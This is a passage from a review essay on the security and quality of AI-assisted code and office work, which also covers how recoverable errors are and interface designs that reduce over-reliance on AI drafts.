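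Sandoval and colleagues found little or no harm. They gave 58 students two weeks to write 11 functions for a shopping list in C, a language in which small memory mistakes can let an attacker take over a program. Half the students received short suggestions from a smaller Codex model as they typed.

The students with AI had up to 22% fewer severe flaws per line of code on average. Before the experiment, Sandoval and colleagues had decided to tolerate an increase of up to 10%, and the results for code that compiled ruled out a larger one. The 10% was a limit and not a measured increase, but later papers sometimes misread it. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development*, for example, reports that the assistant caused "only 10% more security bugs".

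The result looks less favorable when we count the flaws in other ways. Among functions that compiled, students with AI had 2.21 severe flaws per function, slightly more than the 2.09 for students without it. Their code also contained more severe flaws in total, 451 compared with 290, mostly because they finished more functions that compiled, 204 compared with 139.

Sandoval and colleagues also traced where the flaws came from. Students with AI wrote 60% of the lines and 63% of the flaws in their code themselves, so the AI's suggestions were about as risky per line as the students' own work. The two sources were hard to separate, though. One common flaw usually appeared first in a suggestion, but when a student wrote it first, the model often suggested it elsewhere. Code models continue the patterns they find in a file, including flaws.

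### Why the results differ

The type of task probably explains much of the disagreement. In Perry's encryption and signing tasks, security depended mainly on choosing a safe method or library. The assistant often chose badly, and people who accepted its choice had less reason to search the web, where they might have found a warning. In Sandoval's task, most flaws came from failing to check a value before using it, a mistake students made constantly with or without AI. Perry's only C task showed no clear harm either, and participants never copied the assistant's code directly into their answers.

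The students in Sandoval's experiment also had much more time and received basic tests. The tests helped them find code that didn't work, but not necessarily code that was unsafe. One student accepted a suggestion that copied an item's description into a fixed amount of memory without checking its length. The code passed the basic tests, although the description of an item with a very long name would overwrite whatever came next in memory.

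A later experiment by Asare and colleagues, which Mousavi and colleagues summarize, gave 25 students and professionals two programming tasks in C. Copilot made the code more secure on the more complex task and had no clear effect on the simpler one. All three experiments were too small to establish how large the effect was, even for the early assistants they used, but they do show that it could depend on the task.

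### User studies from 2026

*The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment in which 159 freelance developers built part of a website where users register, log in and keep a list of links. A third worked without AI, a third used the free version of Google's Gemini, and a third used the paid version. Everyone was instructed to pay attention to security. The researchers then checked each working program for five common flaws.

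| Flaw | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure password storage | 40% | 17% | 20% |
| SQL injection | 21% | 7% | 14% |
| Cross-site scripting | 79% | 85% | 66% |
| Cross-site request forgery | 96% | 93% | 96% |
| Poor checking of user input | 83% | 90% | 78% |

Programs written without AI avoided an average of 1.81 of the five flaws, compared with 2.07 for those written with free Gemini and 2.26 for those written with paid Gemini. These differences could be due to chance, but there is no sign here that AI made the code less secure.

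Gemini seems to have helped most with flaws that have a well-known standard fix. One developer was about to use the wrong placeholder in a database query, and Gemini supplied the question mark that prevents SQL injection. But few developers, with or without AI, prevented *cross-site request forgery*, in which another website makes a logged-in user's browser send a request the user didn't intend. Only four developers mentioned taking measures against it. If neither the developer nor the task mentions a protection, the assistant may leave it out, and the program will still work without it.

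Mousavi and colleagues studied 44 professional developers, who each did one Java task with Copilot (running on GPT-4o) and another without AI. One task was to open a secure connection to a server. Everyone produced working code, but nobody's code checked that the server's certificate matched the server's name, so an attacker could have impersonated the server. The other task was to let a desktop program read a user's Gmail with the user's permission. With Copilot, 20 of 22 developers got this working, compared with 10 of 22 without it.

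No program in either condition met the strict standard of being fully secure, so the experiment couldn't show whether AI raised or lowered the share that did. Copilot made little difference to individual flaws, but it doubled the number of people who had a working program with security flaws. Code that doesn't work rarely reaches users, so an assistant can increase the amount of insecure software in use without making any single program less secure. However, someone who ran out of time in the experiment might have finished the same insecure program a day later.

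The developers knew that Mousavi and colleagues would assess security, but only two deliberately mentioned it in their prompts. Few realized that their work was insecure. On the Gmail task, 5 of the 22 developers without AI disagreed that their solution was secure, as did 2 of the 22 with Copilot. That difference is too small to confirm Perry's finding that AI makes people overconfident, since most people were overconfident without it.

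In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) watched 14 professional engineers use Gemini 2.5 Pro on small tasks, just after interviewing them about security. According to the paper's main findings, none of the engineers mentioned security in their first prompt, although a later passage gives the number who left it out as 12 of 14. Only two engineers found flaws that the task hadn't mentioned. One noticed that the AI's code for updating a profile took the user's identity from the request, so anyone could edit anyone else's profile by changing a number. The other asked the AI whether any security concerns remained, and its answer included an attack that the engineer hadn't thought of.

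Bappy and colleagues conclude that AI moves security thinking from writing code to reviewing it, when engineers have less time to think about security and do so less consistently. This fits what the engineers said and did. But nobody did the tasks without AI, so we don't know whether they would have thought about security sooner if they had written the code themselves.

### Whether experience protects

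Programming experience seems to help a little. In the experiment by Jost and colleagues, developers with more years of programming wrote more secure code. By a rough calculation from the two effect sizes in their paper, about five more years of experience would lower the average number of the five flaws in a program by 0.25 to 0.5. Developers with 20 years of experience would still leave several of these flaws in an average program.

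Security experience gave no such advantage. Developers who reported some security experience avoided an average of 1.95 flaws, compared with 2.20 for those who reported none. This difference could be due to chance, and "experience" could mean as little as one course. The two groups did equally well without AI, but with paid Gemini, developers without security experience did better (2.68 compared with 2.00). Jost and colleagues suggest that people who feel confident about security may pay less attention to it. They also suggest that people who knew less may have relied more on Gemini, which would have helped them avoid the flaws that Gemini handles well.

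Perry's results are more favorable to training. Participants with security experience copied 7% of the assistant's suggestions for the database task, compared with 25% for those without it. People who had taken a security class also wrote somewhat more secure code overall, though the difference was only just significant. The assistant often gave unsafe advice, so reluctance to copy it helped more than it would with a better model.

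In the Java experiment, nobody at any level of experience wrote a fully secure program. In Bappy's study, the two engineers who found unstated flaws had started their careers at different times relative to the arrival of AI tools. But two people are too few to show much about experience, and nobody in the study had more than five years of it.

General experience is therefore weak protection. Knowing about the particular flaw probably matters more. A programmer who has seen SQL injection before will immediately recognize it in a query built by joining strings, but may never have heard of the check that is missing from a login function.

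### Code in public repositories

Experiments use short tasks and code that nobody will run afterward. Fu and colleagues instead studied Copilot-generated snippets that people had kept in public GitHub projects (*Security Weaknesses of Copilot-Generated Code in GitHub Projects*, 2023). Automatic scanners found weaknesses in 29.5% of the Python snippets and 24.2% of the JavaScript ones, according to Andročec's summary in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026).

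Schreiber and Tippe (2025), in *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, examined 7,703 files, mostly attributed to ChatGPT, and found no identifiable vulnerability in 87.9% of them. The remaining 12% is less than half of Fu's rate, but the two studies used different scanners and different collections of code. Scanners miss some flaws and report others that aren't there. We can't tell from either rate whether AI made the code worse without a comparable set of human-written files.

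Researchers also can't easily tell which code came from an AI. Schreiber and Tippe searched for comments such as "by ChatGPT" and treated the code from that line onward as AI-generated, though a person may have written or changed some of it. Programmers who credit an AI in a comment may also differ from those who don't, perhaps because they are beginners or more careful. The searches date from February 2024, so the files provide little evidence about current models.

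### Code inside a large company

Google avoided most of this problem by recording whether a person or an AI tool produced each piece of code as it was written. *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (Tran, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) uses these records to follow 3.52 million code changes from April 2025 to April 2026. Over that year, AI's share of new code in the company's major languages rose from 29% to 69%. The more detailed comparisons cover C++.

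Before they were merged, AI-generated changes failed to build about 1.3 times as often as human-written changes and received 1.92 times as many review comments that had to be resolved first. But they were also larger, with a median of 89 changed lines compared with 33, or 2.7 times as many, so size alone could account for the extra comments.

After approval, programmers *reverted* (undid) AI-generated changes about 0.9 times as often as human-written ones. This is the study's closest measure of defects that got past testing and review, and it suggests that Google's tests and reviewers caught most of the serious faults. However, people revert a change when something visibly breaks, so a security flaw that nobody has exploited, or code that is awkward to work with, can stay in place for years.

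*Maintainability* is how easily other programmers can understand and change code later. Google's automatic checkers gave AI-generated code 8% more maintainability warnings per line than human-written code, and 6% fewer warnings about correctness and safety. Most of the maintainability warnings were about how files refer to one another. These problems inconvenience later programmers but are seldom bugs.

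The clearest problem was inefficiency. AI-generated code copied data unnecessarily more often, and it spelled out operations step by step where people would have used the company's optimized libraries. Over the year, computing time grew to 1.31 times its starting level for functions written mostly by AI, and to 1.25 times for functions written mostly by people. The gap in memory use was larger, at 1.36 times compared with 1.25. Few programmers would reject a change for using 5% more computing time, but at Google's scale the extra computing could cost a great deal.

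Tran and colleagues didn't assign AI at random. Programmers may have used it for easier or less critical work, so the low revert rate may overstate the quality of AI-generated code. The code also came from many models and tools over the year. Few companies have Google's reviewers and automatic checks, so the same AI-generated code might leave more defects elsewhere.

*Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* (Gəruslu, Aliyeva and Tüzün, 2026) reviews 24 studies and reports both improvements and risks for correctness, security and maintainability. It finds that the results depend on the prompt, the task and the developer's expertise as well as the model.

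### Whether better models and automated review have changed this

Newer models probably make fewer of the best-known mistakes. In Perry's experiment, people with AI were more likely to leave a database open to SQL injection, while in Jost's they were less likely to. The tasks and participants differed, but the change is consistent with the newer model using safe placeholders more often. The 2026 experiments used models older than the best now available, so their results wouldn't show any further improvement.

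Andročec tested newer agents with no human editing their code. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8, and Codex, running GPT-5.5, each built 100 web applications from written specifications. Both then built the applications again with a paragraph of security requirements added to the prompt, such as using placeholders in database queries. Scanners reported about 20 problems per application without the paragraph and between 13 and 14 with it. Many were minor, such as missing security settings, and nobody confirmed that an attacker could exploit them. The number of high-severity problems in the agents' own code fell from 103 to 54, or from about one for every two applications to about one for every four.

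As a side effect, the security paragraph led the agents to install about twice as many outside software packages, and high-severity warnings about known flaws in those packages rose from 198 to 344. Some packages had no purpose in the application. Of the 38 applications whose specifications involved no user accounts, the agents added login or session packages to 36 when the prompt included the paragraph and to 17 when it didn't. Andročec traces most of the added risk to a few packages that have safer equivalents, so naming the packages in the prompt might avoid it.

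These results concern new applications, in which the agent chooses all the basic settings. Changing existing software safely may be harder. Andročec cites SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 requests for new features in real projects, on which only 11.8% of the best agent's solutions were secure. Giving the agent hints about the vulnerability didn't help. These solutions were unedited drafts too, but Dissanayake and colleagues found that people working with agents also miss many hidden faults.

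Asking an AI to review its code catches some of what it left out. Mousavi and colleagues went back to 38 of their participants' conversations with Copilot and asked it to improve the code according to security best practices. Copilot corrected 13 of 14 cases in which the code could use an outdated form of encryption, and it added the missing check on the server's name in 42% of cases. On the more complex Gmail task, it never mentioned three of the protections that every participant had omitted. A newer model than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, might find more, but a model reviewing its own code may well miss the same things again.

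Tran and colleagues had an AI agent rewrite 50 functions, with and without feedback about particular kinds of inefficiency. The specific feedback reduced the targeted warnings from 1.26 per function to 1.12, so most remained.

Automated review also helps only if someone acts on it. One participant in the Java experiment got the Gmail program working and then asked Copilot to review it for security. Copilot recommended storing credentials in encrypted files or a secure vault, but the participant ended the task without changing the code.

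## What makes an error recoverable

A *recoverable error* is one that people can easily find and undo before it does lasting damage. If a colleague notices the badly stored credentials before anyone uses the Gmail program, fixing the code might take an hour. But if an attacker finds them first and reads the emails, fixing the code won't undo that. Six measurable properties of a task make recovery more likely.

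### Whether a cheap and reliable test exists

A test is quick if it takes much less time than doing the task, and reliable if it seldom passes bad work or fails good work. To measure this, a researcher could divide the time the test takes by the time the task takes from scratch, then run the test on work with known defects and count how many it misses. Mathematical proofs written for Lean, a program that checks every step, have such a test. Advice to a company about which of its brands to invest in has no such test, because the company may not find out for years whether the advice was right, and it will never see how the other brands would have done if it had chosen them.

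Some tasks are far easier to verify than to solve, as the AI researcher Jason Wei argues in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (2025). A sudoku takes a long time to solve, but anyone can quickly check a finished grid. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. Checking every claim in an essay can take longer than writing it, and a new diet proposed in one sentence could take years to test.

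Preparation can make checking easier. With an answer key, a teacher can mark a difficult math problem quickly, and with a good set of test cases, a programmer can check code without reading it. Someone has to write the key or the tests first, so the preparation is most worthwhile when many people will attempt the same problem or the same code will change many times.

Wei is mainly interested in what AI will learn to do. Developers can train a model on a task by letting it try many times and rewarding the attempts that pass a check, so AI should improve fastest where checks are quick and accurate. If that is right, a growing share of the remaining errors will be in work that people also find hard to check.

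The argument applies best to tasks where everyone agrees what a good solution is, which is the first condition Wei lists. Fahn and Li, in an article on a University of Hong Kong website, point out that most work in organizations isn't like this. Strategy, policy analysis and consulting advice depend on judgment and context, so a person has to assess them, and another person may disagree. The professional graders in OpenAI's study of office work often disagreed with each other, and spending more time checking might not have resolved their disagreements.

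Even when people agree on what is right, a quick check may cover only part of it. Wei says that any layperson can quickly verify whether a website like Instagram works, but that check can miss security flaws. Most of the working websites in the experiment by Jost and colleagues were open to cross-site scripting, which a layperson would not have noticed. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, an essay about AI safety, argues that buyers likewise miss many of the flaws in a keyboard or a chair because they don't know what to look for, so manufacturers have little reason to fix them. Clicking a link, one of the easy checks suggested in *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026), shows that a page exists but not that it supports the claim.

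### How far an error spreads and how soon someone finds it

An error is *local* if an editor can correct it without changing the rest of the work. One measure is how many other passages the editor has to change for each correction. A misspelled name in a transcript is local, but a wrong growth rate at the start of a five-year forecast is not, because every later figure depends on it. In the company brief, a wrong net income affects one figure, while a wrong revenue may also make the operating margin wrong.

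An error confined to one part of a document can still damage confidence in the rest. In October 2025, Deloitte Australia agreed to refund part of its fee for a 237-page government report that cited papers that didn't exist and misattributed a legal quotation. Correcting a reference list is quick, but Fahn and Li note that the errors led to extra work, a contract dispute and a loss of trust, even if the report's broad conclusions were defensible.

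The next property is that the error becomes apparent soon. A researcher could measure the time between handover and discovery, and how much other work people have based on the error by then. A programmer finds out within minutes that code won't build, but code that is open to SQL injection may work normally for years before anyone attacks it.

Errors become harder to correct over time because people build on them. If a manager copies a wrong figure from the brief into a budget, and someone else uses the budget to plan hiring, correcting the figure means revising three documents and perhaps withdrawing a job offer. *AI Debt* (2026) compares unchecked AI output to a loan, and the extra work that builds up over time to interest.

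### Whether people can undo the action

A researcher could measure how reversible an action is by recording how much time, effort and money it takes to restore the earlier state, and how much of the harm remains afterward. Version-control software keeps earlier versions of a program, so programmers can usually reverse a bad change in minutes. A doctor can't take back a drug that a patient has swallowed, though a second drug can sometimes limit the harm.

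Reversing a code change restores the code but may not undo its effects. If the faulty version charged customers twice, the company still has to find and refund them. A user can undo nearly any draft until someone acts on it, so an error is much easier to correct if it is found before the work is sent, published or used in treatment.

### Whether someone has the knowledge to put it right

A person who could have done the task alone can usually judge the draft and replace the part that is wrong. A doctor who uses AI to draft a visit note could have written it alone, but someone who uses AI to write a letter in a language they can't read could not. To measure how many users could do a task alone, researchers could give similar people the same kind of task without AI and count how many do it acceptably.

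Many office workers seem to think people should use AI only if they understand the work it produces. In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026) asked Microsoft employees what they considered good and bad practice when a coworker uses AI on work that reaches them. About 22% of those who answered wrote that the sender should understand the work well enough to explain and defend it. Some thought people should use AI only where they could have judged the result without it.

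Restricting AI to tasks where people can find its errors themselves would rule out some of its largest benefits. In the Java experiment by Mousavi and colleagues, twice as many developers got the Gmail program working with Copilot as without it. Many of the extra developers who succeeded would probably have struggled to find the security flaws in their programs. A good test reduces this problem because it can let people check work they couldn't do themselves, just as someone who can't solve a sudoku can check a completed one.

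The last property is that the person who finds the error can trace its source and has the knowledge and access to fix it, even if someone else made it. Researchers could measure this by giving recipients work with a known error and recording how many correct it and how quickly. The brief has this property if it cites the page of the accounts for each figure.

People who missed a meeting can't check AI notes of it against their own memory. *The Fabricated Front* (2026), a study of AI in workplace communication, describes how relying on the notes instead of attending can leave fewer people able to challenge them. A project lead in the study worried that the AI could fail to record that someone had been given a task. If that person missed the meeting, they won't know about the omission until someone asks for the work. Keeping the recording would make the omission traceable, but only once somebody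 suspected it.

### The break-even defect cost

These properties determine how much an escaped defect costs. Lijo's break-even defect cost, which came up earlier with catastrophic mistakes in office work, applies to any kind of defect:

- break-even defect cost = minutes saved per task ÷ extra escaped defects per task

If a tool saves 18 minutes per task but leaves three extra defects in every 100 tasks, it saves time overall as long as each extra defect takes less than ten hours to deal with on average, counting everyone's time (18 ÷ 0.03 = 600 minutes). Health economists make a similar calculation when they divide the extra cost of a treatment by its extra benefit.

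The formula also works for a tool that makes people slower but more accurate, but such a tool is worth using only if avoiding a defect saves more time than the break-even value. If people take 10 minutes longer per task and leave two fewer defects per 100 tasks, the tool is worth using when each avoided defect saves more than 500 minutes.

For the AI reviewer that Lijo misled about the error rate, the break-even point was about 95 minutes lost per escaped error, far below the 600 minutes stated in its prompt.

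### Consultants with a problem that GPT-4 got wrong

In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026; working paper 2023), 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group did realistic tasks with or without GPT-4. Their results affected their standing at the firm, and the bottom 5% lost a form of recognition that counted toward bonuses.

About half the consultants worked on a problem that the researchers and the firm had designed to be hard for GPT-4. They had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed the answer.

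| Group | Right answer | Average time | Coherence, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 37.7 minutes | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 30.9 minutes | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 and an overview of prompting | 60.0% | 26.2 minutes | 7.3 |

Consultants who had GPT-4 and the overview saved 11.5 minutes per task but gave 0.245 more wrong answers, so they saved time overall only if each extra wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to correct. For those with GPT-4 alone, the limit was about 49 minutes.

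Both figures are a little more than the 37.7 minutes the task took without AI. If a manager spotted each wrong recommendation and had someone redo it by hand, GPT-4 would still have been worth using, as long as each mistake wasted less than about nine minutes on top of the redo. It would not have been worth using if the company had already started spending money on the wrong brand.

A few uncaught errors can waste more time than many caught ones. Suppose a manager catches most wrong recommendations and loses 40 minutes to each, while each one that reaches the client wastes 100 hours. The average time lost per wrong recommendation then stays below 47 minutes only if fewer than about one in 850 reaches the client.

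GPT-4 may also have made the wrong recommendations harder to catch. Graders who didn't know the right answer rated how coherent and persuasive each recommendation was. By a rough calculation from the paper's estimates, wrong recommendations written with GPT-4 scored about 7 out of 10, while right ones written without it scored about 6. A manager judging by the quality of the argument would tend to prefer the wrong ones.

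The 47-minute figure is imprecise. The paper's standard errors suggest a range of roughly 25 to 80 minutes, and the experiment used only one problem of this kind. It also used the April 2023 version of GPT-4, and a current model might well solve the problem. The calculation would still apply to any problems the current model gets wrong.

The other consultants had tasks that suited GPT-4. They developed an idea for a new shoe in 18 steps, which included brainstorming, segmenting the market and writing a press release. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more steps, worked 25.1% faster and produced work that graders rated about 32% higher on average. Both speed and quality improved, so there is no loss of quality to weigh against the time saved.

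Mistakes in the shoe tasks would often have been easier to recover from as well. A reader can discard a bad idea from a list of ten in a few seconds, but choosing the wrong brand makes the whole recommendation wrong. However, the graders scored quality and didn't count errors, so we can't tell whether the work done with GPT-4 contained more false claims about the market.

### Errors passed to colleagues

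The consultant saves the 11.5 minutes, but a manager or client may spend the 47 minutes. Many people now call such work *workslop*, meaning AI-generated work that looks good but lacks the substance to move a task forward. The term comes from Harvard Business Review's *AI-Generated “Workslop” Is Destroying Productivity* (2025), which reports that the coaching company BetterUp and a Stanford laboratory surveyed 1,150 US employees.

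In the survey, 40% of respondents said they had received workslop in the past month, and they estimated that each instance took an hour and 56 minutes to deal with. Most of it came from colleagues at the same level. In 18% of cases employees sent it to their managers, and in 16% managers or more senior people sent it to employees below them.

Recipients often need longer to repair a draft than the sender would have, because they may first have to find out what the work was for and which sources the AI used, which the sender already knows. Several recipients may also have to do the same checking. One manager in the survey described an unclear email that took an hour or two to sort out because everyone had to meet and go over the information again.

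The person who submits AI output may be unable to help fix its errors. Developers quoted in *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026) complain that AI-generated code burdens reviewers, and that some of the people submitting it don't understand it well enough to evaluate it. The reviewer then has to trace an error without being able to ask the submitter what the code was meant to do.

In the Microsoft survey by Choudhuri and colleagues, 18.9% of those who answered the question about good and bad practice wrote that AI had moved work to the recipient. Some described asking a colleague a question and getting back an AI's answer they could have obtained themselves. The true share is probably higher, because the question didn't ask about this directly. But the respondents all worked for one technology company, where AI use is unusually common.

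### How far to trust the surveys

The workslop survey is good evidence that people receive poor AI work and resent it, but weak evidence of how much time they spend dealing with it. Respondents estimated the time from memory, and many had to guess whether a colleague had used AI. Harvard Business Review acknowledges that sloppy work has always existed. Without knowing how much time people spent dealing with it before AI, we can't tell how much AI has added.

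Some of the estimates are also hard to reconcile. Choudhuri and colleagues cite 3.4 hours a month spent on workslop. At an hour and 56 minutes per instance, that is fewer than two instances a month. People who had encountered workslop estimated that it made up 15.4% of the content they received at work. Both estimates can be true only if these people receive about a dozen pieces of content a month, far fewer than most office workers do. They may have counted every poor email as workslop but remembered the time spent on only the worst cases.

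If 3.4 hours is about right, workslop takes up roughly 2% of a recipient's working month. That loss matters, but it is smaller than most of the time savings in the experiments on AI.

The share of people who admit to sending poor AI work depends heavily on the question. Axios' *AI "workslop" is crushing workplace efficiency, study finds* reports that 18% of AI users in one survey admitted to sending AI content that was unhelpful, low effort or low quality. For the same survey, Niederhoffer, Robichaux and Hancock (2026) give 53% in *Why People Create AI “Workslop”*, based on a question that asked how much of the AI work people sent was like this. It is easier to admit that a small share of one's work is poor than to admit to sending poor work.

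Changes over time are hard to interpret for similar reasons. Fortune's *Workers are lying less about AI* (2026) reports that, in surveys for the software company WalkMe, the share of US workers who admitted to passing off AI work as their own fell from 48.7% in 2025 to 32.5% in 2026. Workers may have become more honest with colleagues, or AI may have become so ordinary that fewer of them consider using it to be passing off work. *AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work* (Lockey and Gillespie, 2025) reports that 66% of employees who use AI at work have relied on its output without evaluating it, but this includes anyone who did so once, on something trivial.

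Some of the surveys also come from companies with something to sell. BetterUp's chief executive co-wrote the 2026 workslop article with two other people, and BetterUp presents its own platform as a remedy on the same page as the survey's findings. The numbers may still be right, but company records such as Chen and Stratton's are better evidence because they don't depend on anyone's memory or on opinions of colleagues.

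### Four kinds of work compared

The table applies the six properties to four kinds of work. Its entries are judgments about typical cases, and many could change in a different setting.

| Property | Transcription | Programming with tests | Clinical advice | Legal citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap, reliable test | Partly: replaying the audio is reliable but slow | Yes for what the tests cover, no for most security flaws | Seldom | Yes for whether a case exists, slower for whether it supports the point |
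| Error is local | Usually | Often, but not if the design is wrong | Seldom: a wrong diagnosis affects later tests and treatment | Usually, unless the argument depends on the case |
| Shows itself soon | Only if the reader knows what the speaker said | Crashes do, security flaws may not | Within hours or after years, depending on the illness | Usually, if the judge or the other side looks it up |
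| People can undo the action | Yes, until someone acts on the text | Yes for the code, no for leaked data | Often not | Yes before filing, only partly afterward |
| User could do it alone | Yes, if they know the language | Usually, for a professional | A doctor usually could, a patient could not | Yes, for a lawyer |
| Finder can trace and fix it | Yes, with the recording | Usually, with the code and its history | A doctor sometimes can, a patient seldom | Easy to trace, but the lawyer has to correct it |

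Errors in clinical advice are the hardest to recover from, especially when a patient uses the AI without a doctor. A patient with the wrong diagnosis may notice only that the treatment isn't working, which also happens when the diagnosis is right. A doctor has a better chance of catching the mistake, but may have to repeat much of the diagnosis to do so.

Programming benefits most from its tests and from how easily code changes can be undone. These protections are most effective against errors that make a program fail visibly, and much less effective against the security flaws that can cause the worst damage.

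An error in a legal citation has most of the properties that make it recoverable until the lawyer files the document. The lawyer can easily and reliably check whether a case exists, but this only helps if they do it. Dell'Acqua and colleagues mention New York lawyers who submitted briefs citing six fictitious cases. After filing, the judge and the other side have to do the checking. They may need longer than the lawyer would have, because they have to rule out a mistyped name or number before they can be sure a case was invented.

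## Ways of presenting and using drafts that reduce the harm

A lawyer who files an invented citation could have checked it in minutes. Some measures try to prompt such checks by making people stop and think before they accept a draft. Others make checking faster, for example by showing people where an error is likely to be. In the search model, the first kind adds minutes of checking, while the second reduces *k*, the average time it takes to find an error.

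To judge a measure, we need to know how many more errors people catch, how much correct help they wrongly reject, and how much time it adds. Counting only the errors caught is misleading, because people who rejected every draft would catch them all. If a measure makes people more accurate with wrong drafts but less accurate with right ones, it raises overall accuracy only when the share of wrong drafts is above:

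- break-even error rate = accuracy lost on right drafts ÷ (accuracy lost on right drafts + accuracy gained on wrong drafts)

A measure that loses 5 percentage points on correct drafts and gains 15 on incorrect ones is worthwhile only if more than a quarter of drafts are incorrect. It could therefore help people who use an unreliable model and harm people who use a more reliable one.

### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

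*Cognitive forcing functions* are design features that interrupt quick judgments and make people think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* traces them to medicine and aviation, where they include checklists and pauses before a diagnosis.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forcing designs on 199 online workers. The workers looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with a similar flavor. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. Some workers immediately saw its suggestion and an explanation. With the forcing designs, workers had to answer before seeing the suggestion, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it.

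| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced over-reliance, but when the AI was wrong, people using them still did much worse than people without AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed. A quarter of the suggestions were wrong, so the table implies that accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right, which cancelled most of the gain. If these effects held at other error rates, the designs would raise overall accuracy only when the AI was wrong more than about 21% of the time. With an AI that was wrong 5% of the time, they would lower it by about 4 points. These figures are rough, because the fall from 72% to 67% could easily be due to chance.

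Workers rated the forcing designs as more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64. They also said they trusted the AI slightly less and were slightly less keen to use the system, though chance could explain both differences. People who trusted the AI more and wanted to keep using it tended to do worse when it was wrong. If users choose designs by how much they like them, they may well choose the ones that protect them least from the AI's mistakes.

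The three forcing designs performed about equally well, which gives no evidence that answering first works better than a short wait. Answering first also takes longer when the AI's output is a long draft. An analyst can write down a growth forecast in a few minutes before reading the AI's, which should protect against anchoring. But to answer first for the whole company brief, the analyst would have to write it by hand, and the AI would then save no time. Answering first makes most sense for only the one or two judgments on which the rest of the draft depends.

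### Deciding who sees a draft, and when

*Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) describes a field experiment at the Swedish company WirelessCar, where developers reviewing each other's code tried one tool that showed an AI's review at the start and another that answered questions on request. They generally preferred to see the review first, but this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. Their preferences don't show which tool helped them find more defects, and people who read the AI's review first may look mainly at the parts of the code it flags.

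Showing a draft to more people can multiply the work of checking it. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports a five-week experiment with working engineers in late 2024. When a reviewer commented on a colleague's code, an AI suggested a patch to address the comment. Reviewers who could see these patches spent 5.5% longer looking at each change because they felt responsible for checking the patches too. The slowdown disappeared when the tool showed the patch to the code's author, who had to check it anyway, and collapsed it for the reviewer. However, the experiment measured time, and a second reader might have caught some bad patches.

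### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, compared AI answers that came with reasons, with links to sources, or with neither. In their experiment, 308 US adults each answered eight yes-or-no factual questions with help from a supposed AI called Theta, whose answers were wrong half the time. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly.

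| What came with the AI's answer | Accuracy, AI right | Accuracy, AI wrong | Time, AI right | Time, AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% | 63 seconds | 53 seconds |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 65 seconds | 63 seconds |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 74 seconds | 83 seconds |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% | 78 seconds | 86 seconds |

Explanations made people accept more of the AI's answers, right or wrong. Accuracy rose by 11 points when the AI was right and fell by less than 5 when it was wrong, so explanations would raise overall accuracy unless about 70% or more of the answers were wrong. The loss was small partly because people accepted 78% of the wrong answers even without an explanation. A persuasive wrong explanation could do more harm on questions that people usually get right by themselves.

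Sources improved accuracy in both cases but added 11 to 30 seconds per question. Adding sources to an explanation also helped in both cases. Showing only the sources, without the explanation, would help people catch more wrong answers, but it would improve overall accuracy only if more than about 43% of answers were wrong. For most tools in use today, providing both is probably better.

Sources make an answer easier to check only for people who open them, and 189 of the 308 participants never did. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source got the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't open any. Those who opened one also took about twice as long, and they may have been more careful to begin with. The links in the experiment led to real, relevant pages that were mostly accurate. An invented or irrelevant source could make an answer seem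 more credible without helping anyone check it.

Evidence that the AI has selected and interpreted may work more like an explanation. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people used an AI fact-checker to help them judge whether sentences were accurate. When they saw its verdict, evidence and reasoning, they did worse than people without help on the sentences it got wrong. Showing two of the AI's outputs with opposing verdicts seemed to reduce this problem, presumably because people could no longer simply accept the answer they were given.

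Contradictions inside an explanation can also reveal an error. One of Theta's explanations included the claim that more than two-thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, along with populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 70% of wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83% of those with consistent explanations. Kim and colleagues did not assign contradictions at random, and only three of the twelve wrong explanations contained one, so those questions may have been easier for other reasons. A tool that highlighted contradictions would still save readers from comparing every pair of statements, but it would miss wrong answers with consistent explanations, which people accepted more often.

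### Marking the parts that may be wrong

Highlighting doubtful passages could help people find errors faster, if the highlights are in the right places. A language model writes one *token* (a word, part of a word or symbol) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. An obvious method is to highlight the tokens that the model gave a low probability.

A low probability often means only that the model had several good options. Suppose a program needs a name for a new variable and five names would do equally well. The model might give each one a probability of 20%, so a tool that highlights low-probability tokens would highlight whichever name it chose. The model might also give a probability of 95% to a wrong symbol that is common in similar programs, and the tool would leave it unmarked. Programmers need to know which tokens will have to change, and those may not be the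 ones the model was likely to write differently.

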